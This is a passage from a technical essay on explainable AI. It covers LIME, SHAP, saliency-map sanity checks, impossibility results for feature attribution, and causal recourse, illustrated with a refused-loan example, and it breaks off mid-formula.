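# Beyond explainable AI: the case for causal, contextual and interactive explanation of machine-learning systems

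## What is explainable AI, and what does it mean to go beyond it?

Explainable AI (XAI) is the research field that develops methods for making the outputs of AI systems understandable to people. Nearly all of its recent work concerns machine-learning models, which are programs that learn from data how to turn inputs into outputs. Examples include a bank's credit model and a program that classifies skin lesions from photographs. A loan applicant, a doctor or a regulator may want to know why such a model produced a particular output, and XAI researchers try to give that person, the recipient of the explanation, an answer.

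The survey *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) traces the abbreviation XAI to a 2004 paper by van Lent and colleagues, and the idea to 1958, when John McCarthy described AI systems that would be transparent by design. The name caught on much later, after DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, used it for a funding programme.

### Why trained models are opaque

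Early AI programs mostly reasoned by explicit rules. A diagnostic program could print the rules it had applied to a patient, and the printout served as its explanation. Gunning and Aha (2019), in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, recall that users found these traces hard to understand, because a summary of a system's inner workings is not yet an explanation. They also recall that the systems failed on messy real-world problems.

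A trained neural network is a long sequence of multiplications and additions, with no list of rules that someone could read. Its numbers, called weights, come from a training procedure that repeatedly adjusts them until the outputs fit the examples. Nobody chooses a weight for a reason they could state, and each weight contributes to many outputs. An engineer with full access can print every weight and recompute any output step by step, and still not know why a particular applicant was refused. Other kinds of model, such as random forests, have the same problem. A random forest takes a vote among many small decision trees. One tree is easy to read, but the combined vote of a thousand is hard to follow.

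An interpretable model, by contrast, has a decision rule that a person can read and follow, such as a short decision tree or a points formula. Gunning and Aha wrote that the most accurate techniques tend to be the least explainable. They illustrated this with a graph they called notional, so it sketches a common belief rather than plotting measurements. Whether the belief is true matters because there is little reason to explain an opaque model if an interpretable one does the job equally well.

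Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, define a "black box" relative to its audience. The developer may be unable to follow the computation, the scientist may be unable to connect it to what they know about their field, and the ordinary user may have no common-sense understanding of it. A remedy that helps one of them can be useless to the other two.

### What DARPA set out to do

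In 2016, DARPA published *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a call for proposals for work that began in May 2017. The goal was to create machine-learning techniques that would let end users "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems. The word "appropriately" matters because Gunning and Aha wanted users to know when to doubt a system as well as when to trust it. An explanation that only makes people comfortable can lead to overreliance, where they follow a system's advice even when it is wrong.

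The programme's planners considered three technical strategies. The first was to modify deep networks so that they learn more explainable features or generate explanations alongside their outputs. The second was to learn models with a readable structure from the start, among which Gunning and Aha include causal models. The third, which the planners called model induction, was to experiment on a finished black-box model from outside and infer an explainable approximation of it. Eleven teams built systems, and a twelfth worked on the psychology of explanation.

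DARPA's conception of the user was ambitious. Gunning and Aha describe a user who has a task and can ask the system why it did something, why it did not do something else, when it fails, and how to correct an error. DARPA's programme page, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, also describes interfaces that turn models into "explanation dialogues for the end user". DARPA planned to judge explanations by what they did for people. In the planned experiments, users would perform tasks with full explanations, with partial ones, with none, and with an ordinary non-explainable system as a control. Evaluators would measure users' satisfaction, their performance, whether their trust was warranted, and the accuracy of their mental model, meaning their working picture of how the system behaves.

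### Two standard tools: LIME and SHAP

Most people now associate XAI with a narrower set of methods called post-hoc explanations, which are produced after training for models that were not built to be readable. Two of these methods dominate.

LIME came first, in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016). It fits a surrogate model, a simpler model that only has to imitate the complex one closely for inputs near the one being explained. For example, to explain why a classifier assigned an online post to a topic, LIME first breaks the post into parts that a person can recognise, such as words. It then makes thousands of variants by deleting words at random and records the classifier's output for each. It fits a linear formula with a limited number of words to these outputs, giving more weight to variants that are closer to the original post. The words with the largest coefficients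 are the explanation.

In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model *g* that makes this quantity small:

$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2+\Omega(g)$$

Here *f* is the original model, *z* is a variant of the input *x*, *z′* lists the parts of *x* still present in *z*, and π weights each variant by its closeness to *x*. The first term measures how badly *g* imitates *f* near *x*, and the second, Ω, penalises complexity. LIME uses only the inputs and outputs of *f*, so it can run on any model.

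Ribeiro and colleagues demonstrated the value of this with a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism". It got 94% of unseen test posts right, but LIME's explanation of one post gave weight to the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers and have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. The classifier had learned an accidental pattern in the dataset, which could not be detected from its accuracy alone.

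They also acknowledged two limits. If the model is highly nonlinear even close to the input, no linear formula will imitate it well. An explanation can also fail because it is built from the wrong parts. For example, a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro" responds to the tone of the whole picture, which no list of image patches can express. Both are failures of faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation matches what the model computes.

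SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced, borrows from game theory. Suppose several players earn a sum together and want to divide it fairly. Lloyd Shapley's solution was to imagine the players joining one at a time, credit each with the change in earnings when he or she joins, and average over every possible order of joining. SHAP puts features (the separate items of the input, such as income) in place of players, and the prediction in place of the earnings. The result is a feature attribution, a list of numbers that divides one prediction among the input features. For feature *i* out of *M* the number is

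$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\not\ni i}\frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

where *v(S)* stands for the model's expected output when only the features in the set *S* are known. The bracket is the change that feature *i* makes on joining *S*, and the fraction is the share of orderings in which exactly the members of *S* come before it.

The appeal of SHAP is a uniqueness theorem. Lundberg and Lee list three properties. First, the attributions plus a base value (the output when no feature is known) must add up to the prediction. Second, a missing feature must get an attribution of zero. Third, if a model changes so that a feature's contribution grows or stays the same whatever the other features are, its attribution must not fall. Among methods that explain a prediction as a sum of feature effects, only Shapley's formula has all three properties. LIME belongs to the same family,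 but with its original weights it breaks at least one of them. With different weights, its regression recovers the Shapley values.

The theorem doesn't specify what should replace an absent feature, and most models cannot run with "income" left blank. A common solution is to fill the gaps with values from a reference input. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, survey the options, including an input of all zeros, the population average and a sample from the training data. They conclude that every attribution method makes assumptions of this kind, and recommend reporting those assumptions with any attribution.

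### A refused loan

*Algorithmic Recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera, 2020) gives the example of a bank that computes a score equal to income plus five times savings, in dollars, and grants a loan when the score reaches 225,000. An applicant with an income of $75,000 and savings of $25,000 scores 75,000 + 125,000 = 200,000, so the bank refuses her.

This rule is an interpretable model because anyone can read it. It is simple enough for the reader to check every explanation by hand, which is impossible with a real network. To show why the methods are useful, we will assume that the applicant cannot see the formula.

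An attribution needs a reference. The original example has none, so we invent an applicant with an income of 80,000 and savings of 30,000, who scores 230,000. The difference in score to explain is 30,000. With two features, there are only two orders in which to swap the reference values for the real ones.

| Order of the swaps | Change due to income | Change due to savings |
|---|---|---|
| Income, then savings | 230,000 → 225,000: −5,000 | 225,000 → 200,000: −25,000 |
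| Savings, then income | 205,000 → 200,000: −5,000 | 230,000 → 205,000: −25,000 |

The averages are −5,000 for income and −25,000 for savings, and they add up to the gap. The order makes no difference here because the score is a plain sum. For such models, Lundberg and Lee give a shortcut, which is to multiply each feature's weight by its distance from the reference value. With an all-zeros reference, the same applicant would get +75,000 and +125,000. These values are just as correct, but they explain how the applicant's score differs from the score of the all-zeros reference.

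So an ordinary attribution assigns five sixths of the shortfall to savings. This describes the bank's formula accurately, but an applicant may well read it as advice and conclude that her income hardly matters. Whether she is right depends on how her savings came to be what they are, which the formula does not include.

### Causes, interventions and counterfactuals

Computer scientists usually write such knowledge as a structural causal model. It consists of variables, equations for how each variable depends on its causes, and a probability distribution over the outside influences. In the lending case, Karimi and colleagues suppose that savings = 0.3 × income + *u*, where *u* covers everything besides income that affects savings and is 2,500 for this applicant.

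An intervention, written do(X = x), sets the variable X to the value x from outside, so that its usual causes no longer determine it. If an aunt tops up the applicant's savings account to 30,000, the intervention is do(savings = 30,000), and the applicant's income does not change.

A counterfactual in the causal sense is a claim about what would have happened to the same individual under an intervention, with outside influences unchanged. If the applicant had earned 85,000, her savings would have been 0.3 × 85,000 + 2,500 = 28,000.

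Counterfactual explanations in the XAI literature are different. They describe how the input would have had to differ for the output to differ. Researchers usually look for the smallest such difference. For the refused applicant, two obvious candidates are savings of 30,000 with the same income and an income of 100,000 with the same savings. *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* (2020) points out that this approach treats the features as if each could be changed independently. A structural causal model includes the causal links between them.

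The difference matters most for recourse, an action a person can take to obtain a different decision. On the causal account, raising the applicant's income to 85,000 is enough, because her savings rise too and her new score is 85,000 + 5 × 28,000 = 225,000. The counterfactual explanation gave an income figure 15,000 a year higher, which was correct for the formula but poor advice to her. The causal result assumes that the savings equation holds for her, which a bank would have to establish.

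### Three meanings of "beyond"

Writers who want to go beyond explainable AI have at least three different aims, and it is easy to quote a writer who has one aim in support of another.

The mildest proposal is to extend the existing methods, and its proponents don't think the field has gone wrong. *xxAI: Beyond Explainable AI* (Holzinger, Goebel and colleagues, 2022) collects papers from a July 2020 workshop at the International Conference on Machine Learning. An announcement from one editor's institute, Fraunhofer HHI's *Beyond Explainable AI* (2022), explains the title. Researchers had developed XAI techniques mainly for classifiers, and contributors extended these to generative models and to systems that learn by trial and error. Other chapters used explanations to improve the model itself, or discussed fairness, causality and law.

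Andreas Holzinger, the first of those editors, had already gone somewhat further in *Explainable AI and Multi-Modal Causability in Medicine* (Holzinger, 2021). He called the usual heatmaps (pictures that colour the regions of an image that contributed to the output) excellent pre-processing steps, but wanted more for medicine. He named the missing element "causability", by analogy with usability. It covers measurements of the quality of explanations, as usability covers measurements of the quality of use. The word does not refer to a causal method. Under this approach, an explanation has to be tested on the person rather than the machine, since whether a pathologist has understood a heatmap depends on what she knew and expected beforehand. Holzinger also wanted pathologists to be able to ask the system "what if" questions, such as what would follow if the cells were slightly bigger.

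With that request he partly adopts the second position, which is to rebuild explanation on causes, context and dialogue. Karimi and colleagues support the causal part when they propose searching for the sufficient intervention that requires the least effort, instead of the nearest counterfactual explanation. The content of a contextual explanation depends on who asks, for what purpose and in what setting. The refused applicant wants to know what to change. A regulator looking at the same refusal wants to know whether the bank treats similar people alike, and an engineer may only want to rule out a corrupted savings field. An interactive explanation is one that the recipient can question, redirect or correct.

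A team in the DARPA programme itself, led by the company Charles River Analytics, applied these ideas. It switched human-level concepts on and off in a model's input, built a causal model of how each affected the output, and presented the result as a narrative in an interactive interface. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (Druce, Niehaus and colleagues, 2021) looks back on the work and reports that explanations have to be closely tailored to their scenario and that causal models allow rich explanations. But it also reports that it is not always clear how to present a causal model to a user, and that people form wildly wrong mental models of AI systems and then hold on to them. Anyone developing this kind of explanation has to address that last problem, because a better account of the causes does not by itself correct a bad mental model.

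The third position, held by Afroogh and colleagues, is to give up the XAI programme. They think further repairs may make matters worse, and they would put the effort chiefly into verification, which means testing a system's outputs against evidence and expert judgement without explaining its inner workings. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin also wants to stop explaining black boxes, at least for high-stakes decisions, but would replace them with interpretable models. Holzinger rejects her advice on the ground that it would mean doing without the best-performing methods. That objection depends on the supposed tension between accuracy and interpretability.

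Afroogh and colleagues want to give up post-hoc explanations of complex models that are offered to users to build trust. They say their criticism does not cover interpretable models or broader conceptions of XAI. They would also keep mechanistic interpretability, which explains a network by finding which internal components carry out which computation, as technical analysis for specialists. They trace the narrow kind of XAI to DARPA and say it funded LIME, but LIME appeared in February 2016, more than a year before the programme's teams began work, and Gunning and Aha cite it as an existing example of one of three strategies. DARPA had also wanted causal models, dialogue and tests on users from the beginning.

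"Explainability" names a wider goal than the methods that carry the XAI label, and Afroogh and colleagues report evidence of this gap. The psychologist Robert Hoffman examined 34 XAI systems published between 2019 and 2021 and ranked their explanations in seven categories, from surface features up to interactive adaptation. Interactive explanations did the most to help people make sense of a system, but developers used them least. Afroogh and colleagues count this against the field. It could equally be a finding about where developers put their effort. On that reading, the wider goal still stands, and the finding shows people who hold the second position what they could work on.

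## What goes wrong with feature attribution and surrogate models?

Critics of feature attribution began with the minimal requirement that an explanation of a model should change when the model changes. They tested this mostly on image classifiers, whose attributions people view as heatmaps.

### Heatmaps that outlive the model

The simplest heatmap shows the gradient, which measures how much a tiny change in each pixel would change the output. Guided Backpropagation computes almost the same thing but sets negative values to zero on the way back through the network, which gives cleaner pictures. Integrated Gradients starts from a reference image, often a black one, averages the gradients along the path to the real image, and multiplies the average by the difference between the two images. Grad-CAM uses the network's last convolutional layer to produce a coarser map of regions.

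Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested these methods in two ways. First, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, until no learned weights remained, and compared the heatmap at each stage with the original. Second, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network on them. It reproduced more than 95% of the shuffled labels by memorising the images, but did no better than chance on new ones. If a method produces the same heatmap for this network as for a properly trained one, the heatmap cannot explain how images relate to their labels.

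Gradients and Grad-CAM passed the test. Guided Backpropagation failed because its heatmaps hardly changed, however much of the network was randomized. Integrated Gradients gave mixed results. The outline of the bird in a test photograph remained visible after several blocks of layers had their weights randomized, and the ranking of pixels by absolute value stayed similar. But the signs became random almost at once, so the correlation between the signed values fell to zero, a change that a person looking at the heatmap would have missed.

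The heatmaps that changed least resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that marks sharp transitions in an image without using a model. Adebayo and colleagues explained this using a network with a single convolutional layer. In that network, the gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the neighbouring units are active. This pattern of activity is constant across a uniform patch of sky but changes at an edge, so edges show up even if the weights are random.

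Later work kept the requirement but cast doubt on much of the ranking. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, pointed out that an image of a handwritten digit contains no other object, so a trained and an untrained network may both respond to the digit. In that case, similar heatmaps are no evidence against the method. They built tasks without this problem. In one, each image combined an object from one group, such as an espresso, with an object from another, such as a baboon, and only the first object determined the label. Guided Backpropagation passed because it highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both objects for the untrained one. They concluded that the test, when done carefully, may be too weak to separate one method from another.

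*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) identifies two further faults in the 2018 test. First, a common similarity score, SSIM, depends on how far two heatmaps vary together. Pure noise doesn't vary with anything, so a method that outputs noise gets an excellent result. The second fault is in the randomisation. If the lower layers of a network don't respond to the surface of a lake, the upper layers can't respond to it either, whether their weights are learned or random. A faithful heatmap will leave the lake blank in both cases, and the test penalises it for the resemblance. Binder has worked on layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), one of the methods that scored badly, but this doesn't affect the argument about the lake. When his team hid parts of the image and tracked how the prediction changed, Guided Backpropagation and several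 variants of LRP did better than the gradient methods that had passed the 2018 test.

Researchers still run the test, but more cautiously. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a systematic review of ways to evaluate explanations, lists it as a measure of fidelity. *Playing the network backward* (2026) uses it but leaves out SSIM because of Binder's result, and *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) treats it as a complementary diagnostic. *GNN-VIEW* (2026) applies it to Integrated Gradients on a weather model and, as a useful control, also compares each heatmap with the raw input. A method whose output never changes, on any task, is not explaining the model, but passing the test is only weak evidence that a method does explain it.

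### One attribution, two opposite models

SHAP and Integrated Gradients have a different weakness. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that an attribution from either method can fail to answer the user's question.

Their theorem covers every method that is complete and linear. A complete method's attributions add up as SHAP's do, with the average output over the reference inputs as the base value:

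$$\sum_{j}\phi_j = f(x)-\mathbb{E}_{X\sim\mu}\,f(X)$$

Here μ is the distribution of reference inputs, which may be a single point. If the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, a linear method also gives each feature the attribution it would get if its function were the whole model. SHAP and Integrated Gradients are complete and linear. The theorem does not apply to the plain gradient or LIME.

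Suppose a credit model has one feature, savings, with a reference value of 0 and a value of 1 for the applicant. Model A outputs the savings value itself. Model B's output rises three times as steeply, reaching 1.5 when savings are 0.5, and then falls by one unit for each further unit of savings. Both models output 0 at the reference and 1 for the applicant, so every complete attribution method gives savings an attribution of +1 in both. Yet saving more would raise the applicant's score under model A and lower it under model B.

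The theorem generalises this under two conditions. First, the reference inputs must put some weight outside the small range of values the user is asking about. Second, the class of possible models must be rich enough to combine any behaviour inside that range with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it, as ordinary neural networks of moderate size can. Then, for any attribution and any local behaviour, some model in the class has both.

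Bilodeau and colleagues use "random guessing" to mean any strategy that ignores the model, such as tossing a coin or always answering "yes". Suppose a user wants to know whether the output falls when savings rise. Sensitivity is the probability of correctly answering "yes", in the worst case among models where the output falls, and specificity is the probability of correctly answering "no", in the worst case among models where it rises. Tossing a coin gives one half on each, and always answering "yes" gives a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0, so both strategies have a sum of 1. A user who sees only the attribution can do no better than random guessing, because she must treat models A and B alike. If she answers "yes" with probability *h*, her sensitivity is at most *h* and her specificity at most 1 − *h*, so the sum cannot exceed 1.

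This result concerns the worst case, so it doesn't mean a typical SHAP value is wrong half the time. Sarpong and Commey describe the theorem as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements together, which is a different claim. If the model is known to be linear, attributions are reliable. The refused applicant's bank used a linear model. Her savings were 5,000 dollars below the reference and had an attribution of −25,000, which gives the correct weight of five.

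Bilodeau and colleagues tested whether the worst case matters in practice. They trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five tabular and three of images, and used attributions to judge whether raising a feature would raise the output on average and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients came close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, probably because both questions concern the model's behaviour near the input. No method did well on the images, but this result is less damaging than the tabular one because each feature was a single pixel, and few people ask about one pixel.

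People do draw conclusions that the theorem shows to be unjustified. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the survival results. Even a value of exactly zero doesn't imply that, because a model can give the same output for the input and the reference while its output still changes sharply with small changes to the input.

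Their remedy is to define the task and query the model directly. To learn whether savings affect the score near the applicant's value, run the model on several nearby values and see whether the output moves. They prove that this works for models with a known limit *L* on how fast the output can change. For one feature, a range of width δ and a change of at least ε, a test with *n* runs never raises a false alarm and detects a sensitive model with probability at least

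$$1-\left(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^{n}$$

With *L* = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five runs give 92%. The number of runs needed rises exponentially with the number of features that may change together, and Bilodeau and colleagues put it at about 20,000 for ten features. That may be acceptable for a credit model, but the number needed for questions about thousands of pixels is not.

### How local is a surrogate model?

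LIME gets models A and B right if it uses a narrow enough neighbourhood around the applicant. For example, if it fits a straight line to model B using equally weighted inputs spread evenly between 0.5 and 1, the slope is −1, which is correct for the applicant. If the inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1 instead, the slope is +1. The recipient sees only one of these coefficients and cannot tell from it how wide the neighbourhood was.

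No neighbourhood width removes the difficulty entirely. Bilodeau and colleagues report a result by Han and colleagues that, for perturbation-based methods, there is always some neighbourhood where the attribution fails to match the model. The variants can also be unrealistic. Removing random words from a post leaves text that no one would write, and changing one of two closely related features can produce a person who couldn't exist. The surrogate then imitates the model partly on inputs the model will never receive. An operator can exploit the difference between these inputs and real ones to hide what the model does in real use.

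Afroogh and colleagues argue more broadly that a surrogate is either unfaithful or of unknown faithfulness, because if it matched the original model completely, the original would no longer be a black box and nobody would need an explanation of it. This argument works against a surrogate meant to replace the model everywhere, but it is weaker against LIME, which is only meant to match the model near one input. A developer can measure how closely the two match there by running both on fresh inputs nearby.

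### Important to the model, uninformative about the world

An attribution can be faithful to the model and still mislead. Suppose a doctor wants to estimate a patient's fever, *z*, in degrees above normal. A skin sensor measures the fever plus the excess warmth of the room, *x*₁ = *z* + *n*. A wall sensor measures only the room's excess warmth, *x*₂ = *n*. The best predictor is *x*₁ − *x*₂, which equals the fever exactly.

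Suppose a patient has a fever of 2 degrees in a room that is 3 degrees too warm. The skin sensor picks up both and reads 5, the wall sensor reads 3, and the model subtracts the second reading from the first to output 2. With a baseline of zero for both sensors, SHAP and Integrated Gradients attribute +5 to the skin sensor and −3 to the wall sensor. These values correctly describe the subtraction, but room temperature is unrelated to fever, so the wall sensor alone carries no information about the patient. A doctor who read −3 as medical evidence might conclude that warm rooms protect against fever.

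Statisticians call *x*₂ a suppressor variable. *Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) traces the problem for machine learning to Haufe and colleagues (2014), and notes that the best model must use a suppressor when one is available, because the suppressor removes noise from another feature. Wilming and colleagues (2022) proposed that a feature should count as important only if it has a statistical association with the target, a rule that popular attribution methods break.

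The choice of rule for absent features changes SHAP's values but doesn't solve the problem. One version of SHAP replaces an absent feature with reference values, and another uses the model's average output given the known features. If fever and room warmth are independent, average zero and vary in the same way, the second version gives the following result.

| Method | Skin sensor | Wall sensor |
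|---|---|---|
| Gradient | +1 | −1 |
| SHAP, absent features set to zero | +5 | −3 |
| SHAP, averaging given the known features | +2.25 | −0.25 |

The wall sensor's share shrinks because knowing the room temperature alone doesn't change the expected fever. It stays nonzero because, once the skin reading is known, the wall reading corrects the estimate from 2.5 to 2. Whether a feature that helps only in combination with others should count as important depends on what the doctor wants to know. She should consider both sensors when deciding which one to repair, but ignore the wall sensor if she wants to learn about fever.

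Clark and colleagues tested whether attributions at least favour informative features in practice. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs in three situations. In the first, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures, so it was a clue. In the second, it appeared on half the pictures of each animal, and in the third there was no watermark. The first network used the clue, since its score on a standard measure, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark was no longer more common on dogs.

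Five attribution methods failed to reveal whether a network had been trained on an informative or an uninformative watermark. For every network, pixels under a watermark received about twice the average importance. The presence of a watermark in the test picture explained between 45% and 67% of the variation in importance, while the type of watermark used in training explained at most 3%. An edge filter with no access to the networks produced similar maps.

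However, the networks in the second and third situations may also have responded to the watermark. The second had reason to subtract it from the animals underneath, as the doctor's model subtracts the room, and the watermark did affect the third, which performed somewhat worse on watermarked pictures. Giving the watermark some importance was therefore correct as a description of the computation. Clark and colleagues also discarded the signs of the attributions, and in the 2018 tests the signs were what changed in Integrated Gradients. It is harder to excuse what happened when they reversed the colour code, so that large numbers stood for dark pixels instead of bright ones. The networks performed as before, but two of the methods then gave the watermark less importance than the same area without it. Importance that depends on whether white is coded as 1 or 0 is a poor guide to what a network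 has learned.

### Which of several attributions is right?

Different attribution methods often give different explanations of the same prediction. Sarpong and Commey report that Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction. A correlation of 1 means that two methods rank the features in the same order, and 0 means that their rankings are unrelated.

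Some of this disagreement arises because the methods measure different things. Sarpong and Commey give the model *f*(*x*) = 1 − *e*^(−5*x*), which rises steeply from zero and then flattens out. At *x* = 1 its gradient is about 0.034, so a gradient method gives the feature almost no importance, while Integrated Gradients with a reference of zero gives it 0.993. Both results are correct. A small change from *x* = 1 would barely affect the output, but moving *x* from 0 to 1 raises it from 0 to 0.993. The choice of reference can matter as much as the choice of method. According to Sarpong and Commey, changing the reference from zero to the average input can reverse the sign of most features' attributions for the same model and input.

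Correlated features can make feature rankings unstable even with a single method. If two columns in a table are nearly identical, one training run may produce a model that relies mainly on the first, and the next may produce an equally accurate model that relies on the second. A ranking that is faithful to each model will then change between runs, and the only way to keep it stable without being wrong about one of the models is to leave the pair unranked. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) states this as a general theorem and includes a machine-checked proof. This is a serious problem for anyone who uses attributions to learn about the world, because an accident of training can decide which column looks important. Someone explaining the one model a bank actually uses needs only a ranking that is faithful to that model.

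A developer also can't simply pick the method with the best score. Sarpong and Commey cite work by Tomsett and colleagues in which several popular measures of faithfulness agreed only weakly, so a method near the top by one measure was often near the bottom by another. Sarpong and Commey say that asking which attribution is correct is usually ill-posed, because the answer depends on which assumptions one prefers. I think this is true of the gradient and Integrated Gradients in their example, but it is too generous to the colour-code result, where nobody chose an assumption on purpose.

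### Reading importance as cause

The public usually sees feature attribution as a simple bar chart. In *EUCA*, Jin, Fan and colleagues (2021) interviewed 32 people without technical training about explanations of decisions in health, safety, finance and education. Participants selected and sorted cards showing mock-ups of twelve forms of explanation. One drawback the study identified was that lay users tend to read feature attribution as a statement of causes. Because the study used paper prototypes and only 32 people, it can show that this misreading happens but cannot reliably estimate how often.

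A chart headed "why your loan was refused" divides the applicant's score among features such as income and savings, but doesn't show how her savings depend on her income. People can understandably mistake it for a causal explanation. Jin and colleagues draw on a review by Miller, who found that people prefer explanations that give causes and compare what happened with some alternative, and the chart seems to offer both. Some researchers have built causal versions of Shapley values that include links between features.

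### What attribution is still good for

Defenders of attribution can accept nearly all of this, as Sarpong and Commey do. They propose a ten-item checklist for studies that report attributions. They think it is correct for an attribution to change with the reference, and they fault researchers who hide their choice of reference or present the result as the only possible one. "Compared with this applicant, savings account for 25,000 of your 30,000-point shortfall" is a true and complete answer to a narrow question.

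Debugging is the best-established use of explanation tools. Even Afroogh and colleagues, who want to abandon the wider programme, say the tools are useful for it. With the newsgroup classifier, LIME raised a suspicion about the word "Posting", and a count of the training data provided the evidence. Clark's cats-and-dogs example suggests keeping those two steps separate, because the glowing watermark did not prove that the network relied on it. The fall in accuracy on pictures where the watermark was no longer a clue was much better evidence.

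Developers can also test an attribution method before they use it for a particular task. Sarpong and Commey describe a protocol by Bastings and colleagues for text classifiers, in which developers plant a known shortcut in the training data, such as a word that gives away the label, and verify that the trained model uses it. They then check whether the attribution method ranks that word near the top. This answers the complaint that nobody knows what a correct attribution looks like, at least for shortcuts that resemble the planted one.

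Only people who have the model and the data can use these safeguards. A developer who receives a misleading attribution can rerun the model, retrain it or try another reference. The refused applicant gets one chart and has no way to find out whether it is misleading.

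## What makes an explanation of a model's decision causal?

Suppose the bank writes to the refused applicant, "We turned you down because your savings were too low." This causal claim can be true of the bank's formula without being true of the applicant's life. The claim about the formula is that a different number in the savings field would have changed the decision. If a clerk had typed 30,000 instead of 25,000 and left the income field alone, the score would have been 225,000 and the bank would have lent her the money. The claim about her life concerns what would happen if she saved more money, and possibly whether people who save are more likely to repay.

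Anyone who can run the formula can quickly check the claim about the formula, but running it doesn't show where savings come from or who repays. Because the claims use similar words, a reader can go from "Your savings were too low" to "I should save more", and then to "savers are safer borrowers", without noticing that each step needs new evidence.

### Causes in the model and causes in the world

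Beckers (2022), in *Causal Explanations and XAI*, distinguishes explanations by their purpose. He considers feature attribution appropriate for explaining a model to someone who wants to understand or audit it. Someone who wants to act needs what he calls an action-guiding explanation, which requires a causal model of the part of the world that the machine-learning model describes, because changing one feature in the world may change others.

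He illustrates the difference by adding a detail to the loan example. Customers with more than a million dollars in savings rent a safety deposit box at the bank. All of them qualify for loans, so a model trained on past cases could learn that having a box is enough for approval. That correctly describes the data and the trained model, but it is absurd as advice, because renting a box doesn't increase a customer's savings.

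If an applicant rents a box anyway, the outcome depends on how the bank makes its decision. Beckers assumes that the bank uses the original formula, so the box doesn't help her. If the bank used the trained model instead, renting the box would get her the loan but hurt the bank, which would be lending to someone whose finances hadn't changed. So an explanation can describe exactly what changes the decision and still be wrong about what makes someone creditworthy.

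Some causal methods examine only the model's behavior. Khademi and Honavar (2020), in *A Causal Lens for Peeking into Black Box Predictive Models*, treat each input feature like a medical treatment and the model's output like the patient's health. They use a sample of inputs and outputs to estimate how much the output changes on average when a feature changes. Because features in the sample vary together, the method reweights the sample to separate each feature's effect from the others'.

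The loan formula shows why the reweighting is needed. Savings equal 0.3 × income + *u*. If the other influences in *u* are unrelated to income, applicants who earn one dollar more have 30 cents more in savings on average, so they score 1 + 5 × 0.3 = 2.5 points higher on average. With savings held fixed, the formula adds only 1 point per dollar of income, and the reweighting is meant to recover that 1.

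An investigator who can query the model freely can set an input to any value and observe the output. Chen, Cai and colleagues (2024) note in *Feature Attribution with Necessity and Sufficiency via Dual-stage Perturbation Test* that this makes their causal model of a prediction unusual, because the outcome is the model's output rather than a fact about the world, and the result of every intervention is available. A researcher who studies incomes and savings can't reset someone's salary and watch what happens, so causal knowledge about the world is much harder to get than causal knowledge about a model.

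The figure of 2.5 points is still useful because it is how much the applicant's score would rise if she earned a dollar more and saved as the equation predicts. Her score would rise by 1 point if someone edited the income field and nothing else changed. She is 25,000 points short, so she would need 10,000 dollars more income at 2.5 points per dollar, or 25,000 dollars more at 1 point per dollar.

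Karimi (2026), in *Position*, sorts the questions people ask of explainable AI in a similar way. "Why are most successful applicants male?" is about the causal model of the world, while a question about feature weights is about the computation inside the predictive model. He lists "How can I change my loan rejection?" separately, as a question about a decision. To answer it, the bank needs its formula to determine which figures are good enough and causal knowledge to determine how the applicant can reach them.

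### Recourse by intervention

Karimi and colleagues calculate the consequences of an action in three steps taken from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The first, abduction, uses the applicant's present figures to find the outside influence on her savings, *u* = 25,000 − 0.3 × 75,000 = 2,500. The second, action, replaces the equation for each variable she changes with its new value, for example income = 85,000. The third, prediction, recalculates everything that depends on the change while keeping *u* the same.

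| What she does | Income | Savings | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75,000 | 25,000 | 200,000 |
| Raises savings to 30,000 | 75,000 | 30,000 | 225,000 |
| Raises income to 85,000 | 85,000 | 28,000 | 225,000 |
| Raises income to 100,000 | 100,000 | 32,500 | 262,500 |

Of the two counterfactual explanations, savings of 30,000 is exactly right because income doesn't depend on savings, but an income of 100,000 overshoots by 37,500 points. Karimi and colleagues prove that acting on such an explanation is guaranteed to produce the promised values only if the features a person changes don't affect other features.

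Ignoring causes can also make advice fail. In their second example, a farming team wants a better rice harvest and can choose where to plant. A model might recommend a higher field. But each 100 metres of altitude lowers the temperature by about 1 °C, and the colder air may cancel the predicted gain.

They therefore search over actions instead of over feature values. In symbols, the search is for

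$$A^*\in\arg\min_{A}\ \mathrm{cost}(A;x)\quad\text{such that}\quad h(x_A)\neq h(x)$$

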